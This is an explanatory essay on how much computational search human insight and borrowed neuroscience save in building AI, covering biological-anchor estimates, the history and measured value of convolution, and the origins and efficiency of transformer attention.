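# How much search human design insight and knowledge of the brain save in building AI

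## What does it mean to borrow the results of evolution's search?

Natural selection produced human intelligence by acting for several hundred million years on enormous populations of animals with nervous systems. AI researchers instead choose a design for a learning system, train it on data, see how well it does, and change the design. Some of their starting ideas come from neuroscience and psychology, which study learners that evolution has already produced. Using these ideas may let researchers skip part of the trial and error that evolution went through. The term "borrowed search" covers this skipped work, as well as the work a designer skips by reusing earlier people's ideas.

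The size of the saving affects forecasts of AI, since some forecasters treat the computation behind evolution as a rough upper limit on how much computation it could take to build a capable machine. It also affects whether research money should go into studying brains or into larger computers. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds or multiplies two numbers, and compare amounts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

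### Search and priors

Searching means trying candidates and keeping the ones that work. Suppose three switches control a lamp by an unknown rule. The switches have eight possible settings, and a rule determines whether the lamp is lit at each one, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. A learner with no assumptions starts with all 256 as candidates. Each new setting it observes eliminates half of the remaining candidates, but the rest still disagree about every setting it hasn't observed, so it can't predict any of them. Even after seven observations, two candidates are left, and they disagree about the eighth setting.

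Now suppose the learner assumes that only the number of switches turned on matters. This leaves 16 possible rules, because there are four possible counts (zero to three) and the lamp may be on or off for each. The other 240 are eliminated before the learner looks at the lamp. Four observations, one per count, are then enough to find the right rule and predict the other four settings. With ten switches, the assumption reduces the number of possible rules from about 10^308 to 2,048 and the number of observations needed from 1,024 to 11.

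An assumption of this kind is a prior, which people in machine learning also call an inductive bias. In a neural network, much of the prior is in the architecture, the fixed arrangement of units and connections, rather than in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required* (Denker and Wittner, 1988) models learning as starting with a huge number of copies of a network, all with the same architecture but different weights, and throwing away those that disagree with the training examples. If the architecture can represent every possible function, the network needs 100% of the possible data and never generalizes. If it can represent only 2^S functions, about S examples suffice at best, since each example eliminates at most half of the candidates. This is an idealization, because real training adjusts one network instead of discarding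 copies, but it shows why choosing an architecture is already most of a search: the choice rules out nearly every possible function before training begins.

A prior can rule out some answers or simply favour some over others. In a 1995 survey, Gordon and desJardins distinguished representational bias, which limits what a learner can express, from procedural bias, which makes it prefer some of the expressible answers to others. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), Goyal and Bengio also count choices about how to train a network as inductive biases, such as training it on unlabelled data first.

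A prior can also be wrong. If the lamp depends on the first switch alone, the true rule is not among the sixteen, and no amount of data will lead the learner to it. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) makes the general point that whether an inductive bias helps depends on what is true of the task. The "no free lunch" theorems establish that no learner beats the others on average over all possible problems, and many people take this as a reason to tailor a design to each task. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that this reading overstates the need, because real problems mostly produce data with simple structure and neural networks already favor simple structure. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from seemingly unrelated domains. If they are right, a good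 part of the prior a learner needs is generic, and a designer can get it without studying the brain.

### The price of evolution's search

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take, using the methods of 2020, to train a "transformative" model, one whose effect on the world would match the Industrial Revolution's. Nobody had trained such a model, so she compared the task with several biological quantities, including the amount of computation evolution used.

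The evolution anchor is her estimate of the computation done in all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which is about 10^16 seconds. She assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any one moment, each with a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, performing 10^4 FLOP per second. That comes to 10^25 FLOP per second and a total of 10^41 FLOP. Because there are so many worms, their combined computation is slightly more than that of seven billion human brains at 10^15 FLOP per second each.

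The count covers only nervous systems. It omits evolution before neurons, as well as the bodies and surroundings that a computer would have to simulate to rerun the process. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* estimates the total differently, by converting the energy the Earth receives from the Sun into FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain or of a whole human body. The resulting upper bounds are 6×10^40 and 2×10^40 FLOP, within a factor of five of Cotra's figure. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the paper is a self-described draft and both methods rest on guesses that could be off by far more than a factor of five.

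To get from this count to a forecast, Cotra needed a premise about efficiency. Under the evolution anchor hypothesis, human architectures and training methods are "about as efficient as natural selection", so design insight has saved almost nothing compared with simulating selection from a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. She stated this premise to see what follows from it, but doubted it herself. Natural populations are as large as their ecological niches allow, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival in the wild is a noisy test of ability. The premise also fits badly with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP to train. By her figures, that is less than the world's animals perform in one second. If researchers were no more efficient than selection, AlphaStar should be about as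 capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. In a 2022 summary of the report, the research group Epoch AI gives her weight on the hypothesis as 10%. She thought it about 90% likely that the evolution anchor's amount of computation, or less, would be enough.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain does while growing up. A billion seconds, or about 32 years, at 10^15 FLOP per second gives 10^24 FLOP. Using this figure assumes that our methods are about as efficient as human learning. Cotra gave this hypothesis a weight of only 5%, and even assuming it was true, she put the likely requirement about a thousand times above the anchor. One of her reasons was that babies may be born with "baked-in priors," or expectations about faces, the structure of language, and where one object ends and the next begins. A computer model would have to acquire these somehow, and the lifetime figure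 doesn't include the search needed to find them.

The anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, and the gap is a rough measure of how much computation evolution used to find the design of the newborn brain. The design itself is compact, since the human genome holds about 750 megabytes. Cotra based another anchor on that figure, though she was sceptical that researchers could quickly come up with anything that packs a brain's worth of computation into so short a description.

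Current systems are much closer to the lifetime anchor than to the evolution anchor. Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the lifetime anchor but 14 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Progress has also been faster than Cotra forecast. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, and Scott Alexander judged it no longer plausible in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

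Human insight accounts for only part of the 14 orders of magnitude. Some of the difference is waste that any engineer would avoid without understanding intelligence, such as running 10^21 worms at once. The comparison is also uneven, because the evolution anchor covers a whole search, including its failures, while a training run is one trial of one design. A fairer total for the human side would include every failed experiment in the history of the field. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered how much more efficient researchers could be than evolution, but declined to settle on a figure.

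### Search, insight or copying

Suppose a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human childhood, still lacked something that brains have. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), calls the missing ingredient "special sauce" and mentions three ways developers could get it. They could search for it by brute force, as evolution did, have a brilliant new insight, or copy the brain. Evolution does much better than random sampling, because each generation starts from the survivors of the one before, so "brute force" is slightly misleading. Developers also combine these routes. Someone who takes the outline of an idea from neuroscience will usually still have to search for the details.

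Searching for a design takes computation, while working one out by insight takes skilled people an unpredictable amount of time. Copying a mechanism from the brain is possible only once neuroscientists understand it, but then takes little effort.

Kokotajlo mainly argues that developers may need less of the special sauce than the brain's intricacy suggests. Evolution had to fit the brain through a birth canal, feed it, and train it in a childhood short enough to survive. A larger brain with a simpler design might have worked just as well, but the body could not have supported it. On this view, much of what evolution found solves problems that a data centre doesn't have, and copying it would save a developer nothing. Kokotajlo cites flight as a precedent. Inventors in 1900 could not explain how buzzards soar, but powered aircraft arrived anyway, around the time that engines matched bird muscle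 in power for their weight. He suggests that the Wright brothers' insights determined who flew first but had little effect on which decade it happened in. More powerful engines made the design problem easier, and he expects larger networks and longer training to do the same for AI. Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods using more computation outperform built-in knowledge in the long run, supports a similar conclusion.

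Flight is one case, and Kokotajlo himself calls it weak evidence. He says a good reply would have to name a property of brains, argue that advanced AI needs it, and argue that developers won't find it soon after they have enough computation. He offers the ability to learn from little data as a candidate, but was not persuaded by it.

### What exactly gets saved

People who say that an idea "saves search" may have quite different savings in mind. A simple product keeps them apart:

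total computation = designs tried × examples per training run × computation per example

A good idea can reduce the number of designs tried. If a laboratory would otherwise have tested a thousand architectures, and a hint from biology leads it to a good one after ten, the hint has cut the number of tests by a factor of 100, even if training the chosen architecture takes as much compute as it would have without the hint. This saving is the closest to the work evolution did in searching through designs. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody records the experiments that a hint made unnecessary.

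An idea can also reduce the computation that each training run needs. The usual measure of this is the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defined it for improvements that developers add to a model after its main training. If a model is trained with computation C and then improved, and an unimproved model would need an estimated computation C′ to perform equally well, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the improved model does as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the computation.

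Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, apply compute-equivalent gain to the training method itself and let the gain vary with scale. If an old method uses computation C, and a new one gets the same performance from C/f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale. When they compared two language-model architectures, the gain of the newer one rose from 7.9 to 29 as they set a harder performance target, so a compute-equivalent gain is incomplete without the scale at which it was measured.

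Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years. That figure compares only successful designs and excludes the computation researchers spent on unsuccessful ones in those years.

Sample efficiency, which means needing fewer examples, is also different from needing less computation for training, though people often confuse the two. By Cotra's figures, AlphaStar went through about 10,000 human lifetimes of experience, so its sample efficiency was very poor. Yet its training took only about a tenth of the computation that one human brain performs by adulthood, because its network was so much smaller than a brain. A developer would want the human's way of learning if data were scarce, but might reasonably prefer AlphaStar's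 if computing power were.

### Where the insight comes from

Neuroscience is only one source of ideas that reduce the computation needed to build AI. Training by reward and teaching easy material before hard both have roots in the psychology of animal learning. Many other improvements have no biological model. Gundlach and colleagues tested some of these, including new optimizers (rules for adjusting the weights), normalization (keeping the signals inside a network on a common scale) and schedules for how large the adjustments should be at each stage of training. Mathematicians and engineers worked these out, largely by trial and error. A developer who adopts one is borrowing from their search, to which evolution's 10^41 FLOP contributed only indirectly, by producing the people who did it.

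A design can also resemble the brain without having been borrowed from it, because engineers sometimes arrive at one for their own reasons and notice the biological parallel afterwards. We can credit evolution with a saving only if we find that the designers took the idea from biology and would have needed more trials without it.

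## What did convolution take from the visual cortex, and how much does it save?

People who say that AI borrowed from the brain usually cite convolution, and the published record is good enough to check what was borrowed and from whom. A convolutional network slides a small window of weights across an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The sums form a grid called a feature map, which shows where a small pattern, such as a vertical edge, occurs in the image. Later layers apply the same procedure to the feature maps, so they detect larger and more complicated patterns.

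### From cat cortex to trained networks

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel put fine electrodes into the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats and shone spots and bars of light onto the animals' retinas. *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959) describes 45 cells from 24 cats. They watched each cell for two to nine hours. A typical cell responded to light only in one patch of the retina, its receptive field. Light in some parts of the patch made the cell fire more, and light in other parts suppressed it. Because these parts tended to be long and narrow, a bar of light at the right angle worked far better than a round spot. One cell fired strongly at a vertical slit of light but did not respond to a horizontal one.

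Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted 303 cells into 233 "simple" and 70 "complex" ones. A simple cell responds only to a bar at a particular angle and position, while a complex cell responds to a bar at a particular angle anywhere within a larger area. They suggested that a complex cell gets its input from a group of simple cells that all respond to the same angle at slightly different positions, so that an edge at that angle anywhere in the area sets off at least one of them. They warned readers not to take the scheme literally, but they also suggested that if complex cells fed into higher cells in the same way, an animal could recognise a shape wherever it fell on the retina.

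Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built Hubel and Wiesel's scheme as a computer simulation. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) stacks pairs of layers. In each pair, "S-cells" modelled on simple cells detect a pattern in a small window, and "C-cells" modelled on complex cells respond if any of several neighbouring S-cells does. After a few such pairs, the cells at the top respond to a shape regardless of its position. His earlier network, the cognitron, treated the same shape in two places as two different shapes. Fukushima knew that other researchers had found complex cells with direct connections from the relay station below the cortex, which the scheme did not allow for, but he kept it as a description of the main flow of information.

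For the simulation to work, an S-cell that detects a vertical edge in one corner needs counterparts that detect vertical edges everywhere else. Fukushima assumed that all the S-cells in a group have identical input weights, shifted in position. This is weight sharing, and he did not get it from Hubel and Wiesel. He wrote that nobody knew whether real synapses change together like this, or how they could. In his simulation, the program picked out the S-cell that responded most strongly to an image, strengthened its connections, and copied the change to every other cell in its group. Martin and Pittman, in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, pointed out that the cortex repeats much the same line detector across the visual field, so its detectors share weights in a sense. The cortex therefore suggested using the same detector everywhere, but Fukushima had to invent a way to keep the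 copies identical during learning.

The Neocognitron learned without being told whether its answers were right. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, kept the alternating layers but trained them with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how each weight should change to reduce it. They called their network reminiscent of the Neocognitron, but credited weight sharing to a 1986 paper on backpropagation by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. They justified the design by arguing that a detector that is useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in others, since the strokes of a handwritten digit move around. This argument didn't rely on biology, and the paper cites no physiology. After three days of training on 9,840 images, most of them digits from American zip codes, the network misread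 3.4% of the test images.

AlexNet made convolution the standard method in 2012. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into a thousand classes. It had five convolutional layers, three ordinary ones and 60 million weights, about 23,000 times as many as the zip-code network. The correct class was missing from its top five predictions for 17.0% of the test images, a considerably lower error rate than that of any earlier system.

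The networks in this line of work learned their edge detectors during training; nobody copied them from the cortex. When Martin and Pittman trained networks with shared weights on letters and digits, the first layer developed detectors for lines and edges at particular angles, much like the ones in the cortex. Neyshabur (2020) notes in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* that the first layer of a convolutional network learns something close to Gabor filters, the standard mathematical description of such detectors, but that the network performs worse if an engineer puts real Gabor filters there instead.

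Local windows, the alternation of detecting and pooling, and the idea of repeating both in a hierarchy came from the visual cortex. Engineers added the identical weights and the training method. Fukushima clearly took his part from biology. It is harder to judge whether the field would have needed many more trials without it, because Le Cun and colleagues could justify the same structure from the geometry of images alone. But they already knew of the Neocognitron, and it is easier to find an argument for a design that already exists.

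### Counting the weights

A small example shows how strong the assumptions are. Suppose a layer computes one feature map of 32 by 32 pixels from a grey image of the same size, so it has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs. The example ignores the slight complication at the borders, where the window hangs over the edge.

| Design | Separate weights | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| Every output connected to every pixel | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
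| Every output connected to its own 3 by 3 window | 9,216 | 9,216 |
| The same nine weights used in every window | 9 | 9,216 |

Local windows cut the number of weights by a factor of 114, and sharing weights cuts it by a further factor of 1,024. Together they cut it by a factor of about 117,000, or five orders of magnitude. This doesn't necessarily take five off the 17 orders of magnitude between the evolution and lifetime anchors.

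That would be a mistake, because a weight is not a candidate that someone has to try, and backpropagation doesn't test combinations of weights either. If it did, the saving would be far larger than five orders of magnitude. Even if weights could only be on or off, nine of them would have 512 combinations, while the number of combinations of a million weights has more than 300,000 digits. Backpropagation works out a better direction for all the weights at once, and the computation this takes is roughly proportional to the number of multiplications. The last column of the table is therefore the one that matters for computation per example, and it shows a saving of a factor of 114, all of it from locality. Sharing weights doesn't reduce this computation, because the zip-code network had only 2,578 free weights but a computer still had to do the arithmetic for each of its 98,442 connections.

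Sharing weights can still reduce the number of examples a network needs, because it has fewer weights to learn, but the reduction depends on the task. Martin and Pittman tested this by training three kinds of network on handwritten digits from bank cheques, using up to 35,200 examples. The fully connected network had 62,210 weights, the one with local windows 77,250, and the one with local, shared windows 4,857. The network with shared weights did only slightly better than the others, mostly when the training set was small. Given enough data, networks of nearly every shape they tried reached error rates of 4–5%, while a person sorting the same badly cropped digits got 3.4% wrong. They advised spending money on collecting examples rather than on improving the architecture. However, each digit had already been cut out of its background and scaled to a standard size, so the networks had little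 need to recognise digits in different positions, which is where sharing helps most.

The ratio of weights also doesn't measure how many other architectures researchers would have tried before finding convolution, because it compares convolution with only one alternative.

### A proof that the saving can be large

A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional network can, with most of its weights set to zero and the right ones set equal. Any advantage of convolution must therefore come from which weights training finds. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that this advantage is very large on some tasks.

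Their proof uses a symmetry. Suppose someone scrambles every image with the same rotation, which here means making each new pixel value a mixture of all the old ones while keeping the distances between images unchanged, rather than turning the picture on the page. A fully connected network that starts with random weights drawn from a bell curve and learns by ordinary gradient descent will do exactly as well on the scrambled images as on the originals. Its training doesn't depend on the inputs being separate pixels, so it can't make use of the fact that they are.

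The simplest example shows why this requires more training data. Each image has *d* pixels, all zero except one, which is either +1 or −1, and the task is to report its sign. Because of the symmetry, the network's answer for a new image can depend only on the image's inner product with each training image, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding pixels. If the non-zero pixel was always zero in training, every inner product is zero whatever the pixel's sign, and the network does no better than chance. After *d*/2 examples, which is 512 for a 32 by 32 image, at least half of the pixels are still new, so the network gets at least a quarter of the images wrong. A convolution with a single shared weight needs only one example, because whatever it learns about one pixel applies to all of them.

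Li and colleagues' main result is for a task in which the learner must decide whether the squares of the first half of the inputs add up to more than the squares of the second half. The number of examples a fully connected network needs grows as *d*², while a fixed number is enough for a convolutional network at any image size. For *d* = 1,024, *d*² is about a million. When they trained real networks to decide which of two colour channels was stronger in a 32 by 32 image, the convolutional ones did consistently better, both on random noise and on photographs. The proof does not cover every training method. For Adam, a popular optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, they proved only, on a different task that resembles telling textures apart, that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to *d*.

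Convolution saves more training examples as images get larger, so no single number can express the saving. But Li and colleagues chose these tasks to bring out the saving. Recognising a dog in a photograph may depend much less on treating every pixel alike, and only experiments can show how much less.

### What happens when the network has to find locality itself

Neyshabur took the structure out of a convolutional network piece by piece. The original network had eight convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, and it correctly classified 88.8% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A second version kept the local windows but gave each window its own weights instead of sharing them, and it scored 86.1%. A third version, in which every unit was connected to every unit in the layer below, scored 64.8%. Local windows therefore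 account for 21 of the 24 points between the best and worst versions, and shared weights for less than three. On a set of photographed house numbers, sharing weights made no difference.

On these small pictures, most of the measured benefit comes from locality, which Hubel and Wiesel saw in the cat, and little comes from sharing, which engineers added. The table of weights gave the opposite impression because sharing had by far the larger factor there. Judged by the measured benefit, neuroscience deserves more of the credit than engineering.

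However, locality is also the part of convolution that a machine can find by itself. Neyshabur took a shallower network, with one fully connected layer in place of a convolution and 256 million weights in total, and trained it with a method called β-LASSO, which pushes all the weights towards zero at each step and deletes those that fall below a threshold. The network reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.6% under ordinary training and 85.9% for the version with built-in local windows. The weights that survived in the first layer were clustered in small neighbourhoods of the image. β-LASSO has no information about which pixels are neighbours, and would work equally well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way, so a general preference for few connections, combined with photographs, was enough to produce local receptive fields.

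Neyshabur's figures allow a rough estimate of how much extra computation this independence required. The eight-layer convolutional network does about 3.4 million multiplications per image and reached 88.8% accuracy after 400 passes through the training images. The fully connected network does about 256 million per image and ran for 4,000 passes, so it used about 750 times as much computation, yet its accuracy was 3.6 points lower. The estimate is crude because it combines the effects of locality, sharing and depth, and nobody tuned either network to reduce computation. The fully connected network might have done nearly as well with a shorter run, but it might have needed far more computation to reach 88.8%. Still, the estimate suggests a compute-equivalent gain of two or three orders of magnitude for small pictures and a small training set, much less than the difference of five orders of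 magnitude in the number of weights.

Weight sharing did not emerge in this experiment. Neyshabur's theoretical analysis suggests that sharing helps only when the pattern of equal weights is simple to describe, so encouraging weights to become similar isn't enough. The automated architecture searches of the time did not discover convolution either, because their designers included it as a ready-made part.

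In *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network for a while, converted it into the fully connected network that computes the same function, and continued training it with all its connections free to change. The converted network performed well if it had first trained long enough as a convolutional one. Good weights therefore exist for a fully connected network, but gradient descent from a random start rarely finds them. Convolution brings the search close to good weights, and the network can then do without the constraint.

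### Whether more data can replace the prior

All of Neyshabur's training sets were small, and a prior matters most when data is scarce. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) tested how accurate a fully connected network, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), could become with many more images. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, their best MLP reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for ResNet18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers. A larger MLP reached 94.2% after they trained it on about 12 million labelled photographs from a bigger version of ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. The convolutional network was trained on only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so the MLP used about 240 times as many to reach similar accuracy.

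On the harder ImageNet test, the MLP did not match ResNet18, which scored 69.7% without additional data. The MLP scored 43.3% after training on its 12 million images, and 51.5% when the experimenters averaged its answers over a hundred different crops of each test picture. Part of the gap comes from resolution, because the MLP worked with pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The gain from averaging over crops suggests that the MLP also had trouble with objects that were not in the centre, as one would expect of a network without convolution.

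Bachmann and colleagues also helped the MLP by randomly flipping, cropping and blending the training images, a common practice called data augmentation. Without it, a network trained on the 12 million photographs scored only 69.9% on CIFAR-10, worse than one trained only on augmented CIFAR-10 images. Cropping a picture moves the object in it while the label stays the same, so the network learns from examples that position doesn't matter. A convolutional network has much of this knowledge built in. The researchers still used human insight in the MLP experiment, but they supplied it through the data instead of the architecture.

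Bachmann and colleagues also measured how an MLP's error falls with training computation. The part of the error that more computation can remove shrank as a power law, with scaling exponents between 0.12 and 0.35 on three test sets. Halving this removable error takes about seven times as much computation at the highest exponent and more than three hundred times as much at the lowest. With 100 times the computation, an MLP should be trained on about 20 times as many images and have five times as many weights, whereas the usual advice for transformers, the architecture behind language models, is to increase both data and weights about tenfold. A network without a prior for images has to make up for it mainly with data, so extra computation is of limited use without more images.

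### The vision transformer and the reply from convolution

The best-known challenge to convolution came from the vision transformer, which drops only some of convolution's built-in assumptions about images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches and fed them to a transformer as if they were the words of a sentence. Transformers use attention, which lets every patch draw on information from every other patch, however far apart they are. After pre-training on large datasets, the vision transformer did as well as the best convolutional networks and took substantially less computation to train. It had more trouble learning from small datasets. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) summarized early evidence that vision transformers outperform ResNets by a significant margin when both models and datasets are large.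 Many people concluded that less built-in knowledge is better, at least for those with enough data.

A vision transformer still has plenty of built-in knowledge. Its patches consist of neighbouring pixels, and it applies the same weights to each patch. This first step is a convolution whose window moves a full patch at a time. The later layers also use the same weights for every patch, but they are not restricted to local windows. The vision transformer's success is evidence that this restriction becomes unnecessary after the first step with enough data, but not that a network could do without locality and weight sharing altogether. The MLP is a better test of that, and it was still far behind on ImageNet.

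The comparison was also unfair to convolution, because its convolutional networks were older designs. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) combined improvements that researchers had mostly studied separately over the previous decade. The resulting network used no attention and was competitive with the best vision transformers on several benchmarks. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) then tested the claim about scale directly. They trained convolutional networks of increasing size on JFT-4B, a very large labelled image collection at Google, using from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on the company's AI chips. Error fell along a power law over the whole range. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the networks matched the published results of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of compute, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy.

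If that result is right, the apparent crossover had more to do with which convolutional networks people had trained, and for how long, than with convolution itself. Smith and colleagues used published figures for the transformers instead of training their own, so they could have missed a modest difference in either direction. They also tested only how well the networks classify photographs, and a comparison from 2023 can't establish which architecture is best for the vision models developers are training now.

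The experiments indicate that convolution's prior becomes less valuable as data grows. Compared with a fully connected network, it reduced computation by perhaps a factor of 100 to 1,000 on 50,000 small pictures, but on the easier tests 12 million additional photographs could replace it. Compared with a vision transformer, which shares much of the same prior, it saved roughly nothing at the largest budgets, though it did no harm. It is still unknown whether its value would ever fall to zero against a network with no prior for images. Bachmann and colleagues expected that an MLP would need billions of labelled images and thousands of chips to overtake convolution, but they ran all their experiments on a single graphics card.

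## How much computing have attention and later design changes saved?

Attention, the central operation of the transformer, is another design idea whose name suggests that it came from the study of minds. The designer of a convolutional network decides in advance which pixels each unit can draw on, whereas an attention layer uses its trained weights to calculate, for each input, which other parts of that input matter to each part.

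### How an attention layer works

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer then updates each word's vector with information from the others. To do this, it multiplies the vector by each of three matrices of learned weights, which gives three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful for this word, the key describes what information the word can supply, and the value is the information itself.

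To update a word, the layer multiplies its query with every word's key, number by number, and adds up the products. This sum, the dot product, is large when query and key match well. The layer divides each dot product by the square root of *d*ₖ, the number of entries in a key. A function called the softmax then turns the results into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer uses these weights to average the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the calculation for all the words at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices:

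Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √*d*ₖ) V

Suppose a layer is updating the word "it" in a text that also contains "cat" and "slept". The query for "it" is (2, 0, 1, 0). The keys also have four entries, so the layer divides each dot product of the query and a key by two, the square root of four.

| Word | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
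| cat | (2, 0, 0, 3) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| slept | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| it | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (5, 5) |

The softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, here 11.11. The weighted average of the values is about (7.1, 2.9), so the new vector for "it" comes mostly from "cat".

The division matters more for longer keys. If the entries of queries and keys are independent random numbers with variance one, their dot product has variance *d*ₖ, so with 64 entries a typical dot product is about 8 in size. Since *e*⁸ is about 3,000, the softmax without the division would often give almost all the weight to one word, and backpropagation's error signal would nearly vanish.

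Vaswani and colleagues ran eight such calculations side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices, so that one could represent grammar, for example, and another meaning. They made the vectors in each calculation an eighth as long, which kept the total amount of computing about the same.

The attention formula doesn't depend on word order, so shuffling a sentence would leave each word's new vector unchanged. The designers therefore added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark its position. When they let the network learn its own position markers, the results were nearly identical. After each attention step, a small ordinary network processes each word separately, using the same weights for every word. Vaswani and colleagues compared this to a convolution with a window one word wide.

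### From aligning words to dropping recurrence

Attention of this kind came out of work on machine translation. In 2014, most neural translation systems used recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary in a fixed-length vector. An encoder network compressed the source sentence into a single vector, and a decoder network wrote the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck because it had to hold the whole sentence, however long.

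They kept a separate vector for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, their decoder scored each vector against its current state, turned the scores into weights with a softmax, and took the weighted average of the vectors. In later terminology, the decoder's state was the query, and each source word's vector was both key and value. They trained the small network that computed the scores together with the rest of the model, without labels showing which words corresponded. The model learned, for example, to reverse the word order when translating "European Economic Area" into French.

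Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks with and without attention for about five days each on the same English and French text, then scored their translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. When trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the network with attention scored 26.75 and the one without it scored 17.82. The network without attention got much worse as sentences grew longer, while the one with attention did as well on sentences of 50 words or more as on shorter ones. A conventional system assembled from separately tuned parts scored 33.30, but much of its lead came from rare words missing from the networks' vocabulary.

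For the next few years, most researchers added attention to recurrent networks. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence, so the words of a sentence in their transformer exchange information only through attention. They gave three reasons for the change.

A recurrent network can't process the fiftieth word until it has finished the forty-ninth, whereas an attention layer processes all the words in parallel and so makes better use of chips that do many calculations at once. Attention also links distant words directly, which makes the connection between them easier to learn. In a recurrent network, information from the first word of a sentence has to be preserved through every intermediate step to reach the last word.

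The remaining reason was the amount of arithmetic. For a sentence of *n* words and vectors of *d* numbers, it grows as *n*²*d* in an attention layer and as *nd*² in a recurrent one. With 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, these come to about 1.3 million for attention and 13 million for recurrence. But with 5,000 words, attention takes about ten times as much arithmetic as recurrence.

### Whether psychology supplied the idea

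Bahdanau and colleagues' argument for attention started from a fault in an existing translation system, and Vaswani and colleagues' three reasons for it are about computation. Neither argument starts from psychology. Bahdanau and colleagues built on the older idea of alignment, a translation system's record of which source word each translated word came from, and described their procedure as a "soft" search through the sentence. They use the word "attention" only after the equations, in a remark that begins with "intuitively".

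The mechanism also differs from what psychologists usually mean by attention, which is selecting some information because a person can't process all of it. A transformer compares every word with every other and computes a value for each word, then gives most of the values small weights. The weighting doesn't reduce the amount of computing, and on long texts the comparisons take more computing than any other step.

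Bahdanau and colleagues may well have been thinking of how human translators look back at the source text as they write, but anyone can notice that without reading research on the mind. Neuroscientists have since compared transformers with models of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. They found the resemblance after the design existed, so it can't have saved the designers any trials. Attention is a human insight, but there is little reason to credit evolution's search with it.

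### What the transformer saved on translation

Vaswani and colleagues estimated how many FLOP their systems and earlier ones took to train. These are some of the results for English-to-German translation. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose outputs the developers combine.

| System | BLEU score | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT + RL (recurrent) | 24.6 | 2.3×10^19 |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.16 | 9.6×10^18 |
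| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7×10^19 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3×10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3×10^19 |

The base transformer beat the single recurrent system with a seventh of the computation, the single convolutional system with a third, and the convolutional ensemble with about a twenty-third. Since the transformer also translated better, the gap in computation would be larger at equal quality. But an ensemble uses much more computation for a little more accuracy, so the comparisons with single systems are fairer. The base transformer did worse than its rivals on English to French, where only the larger transformer beat them.

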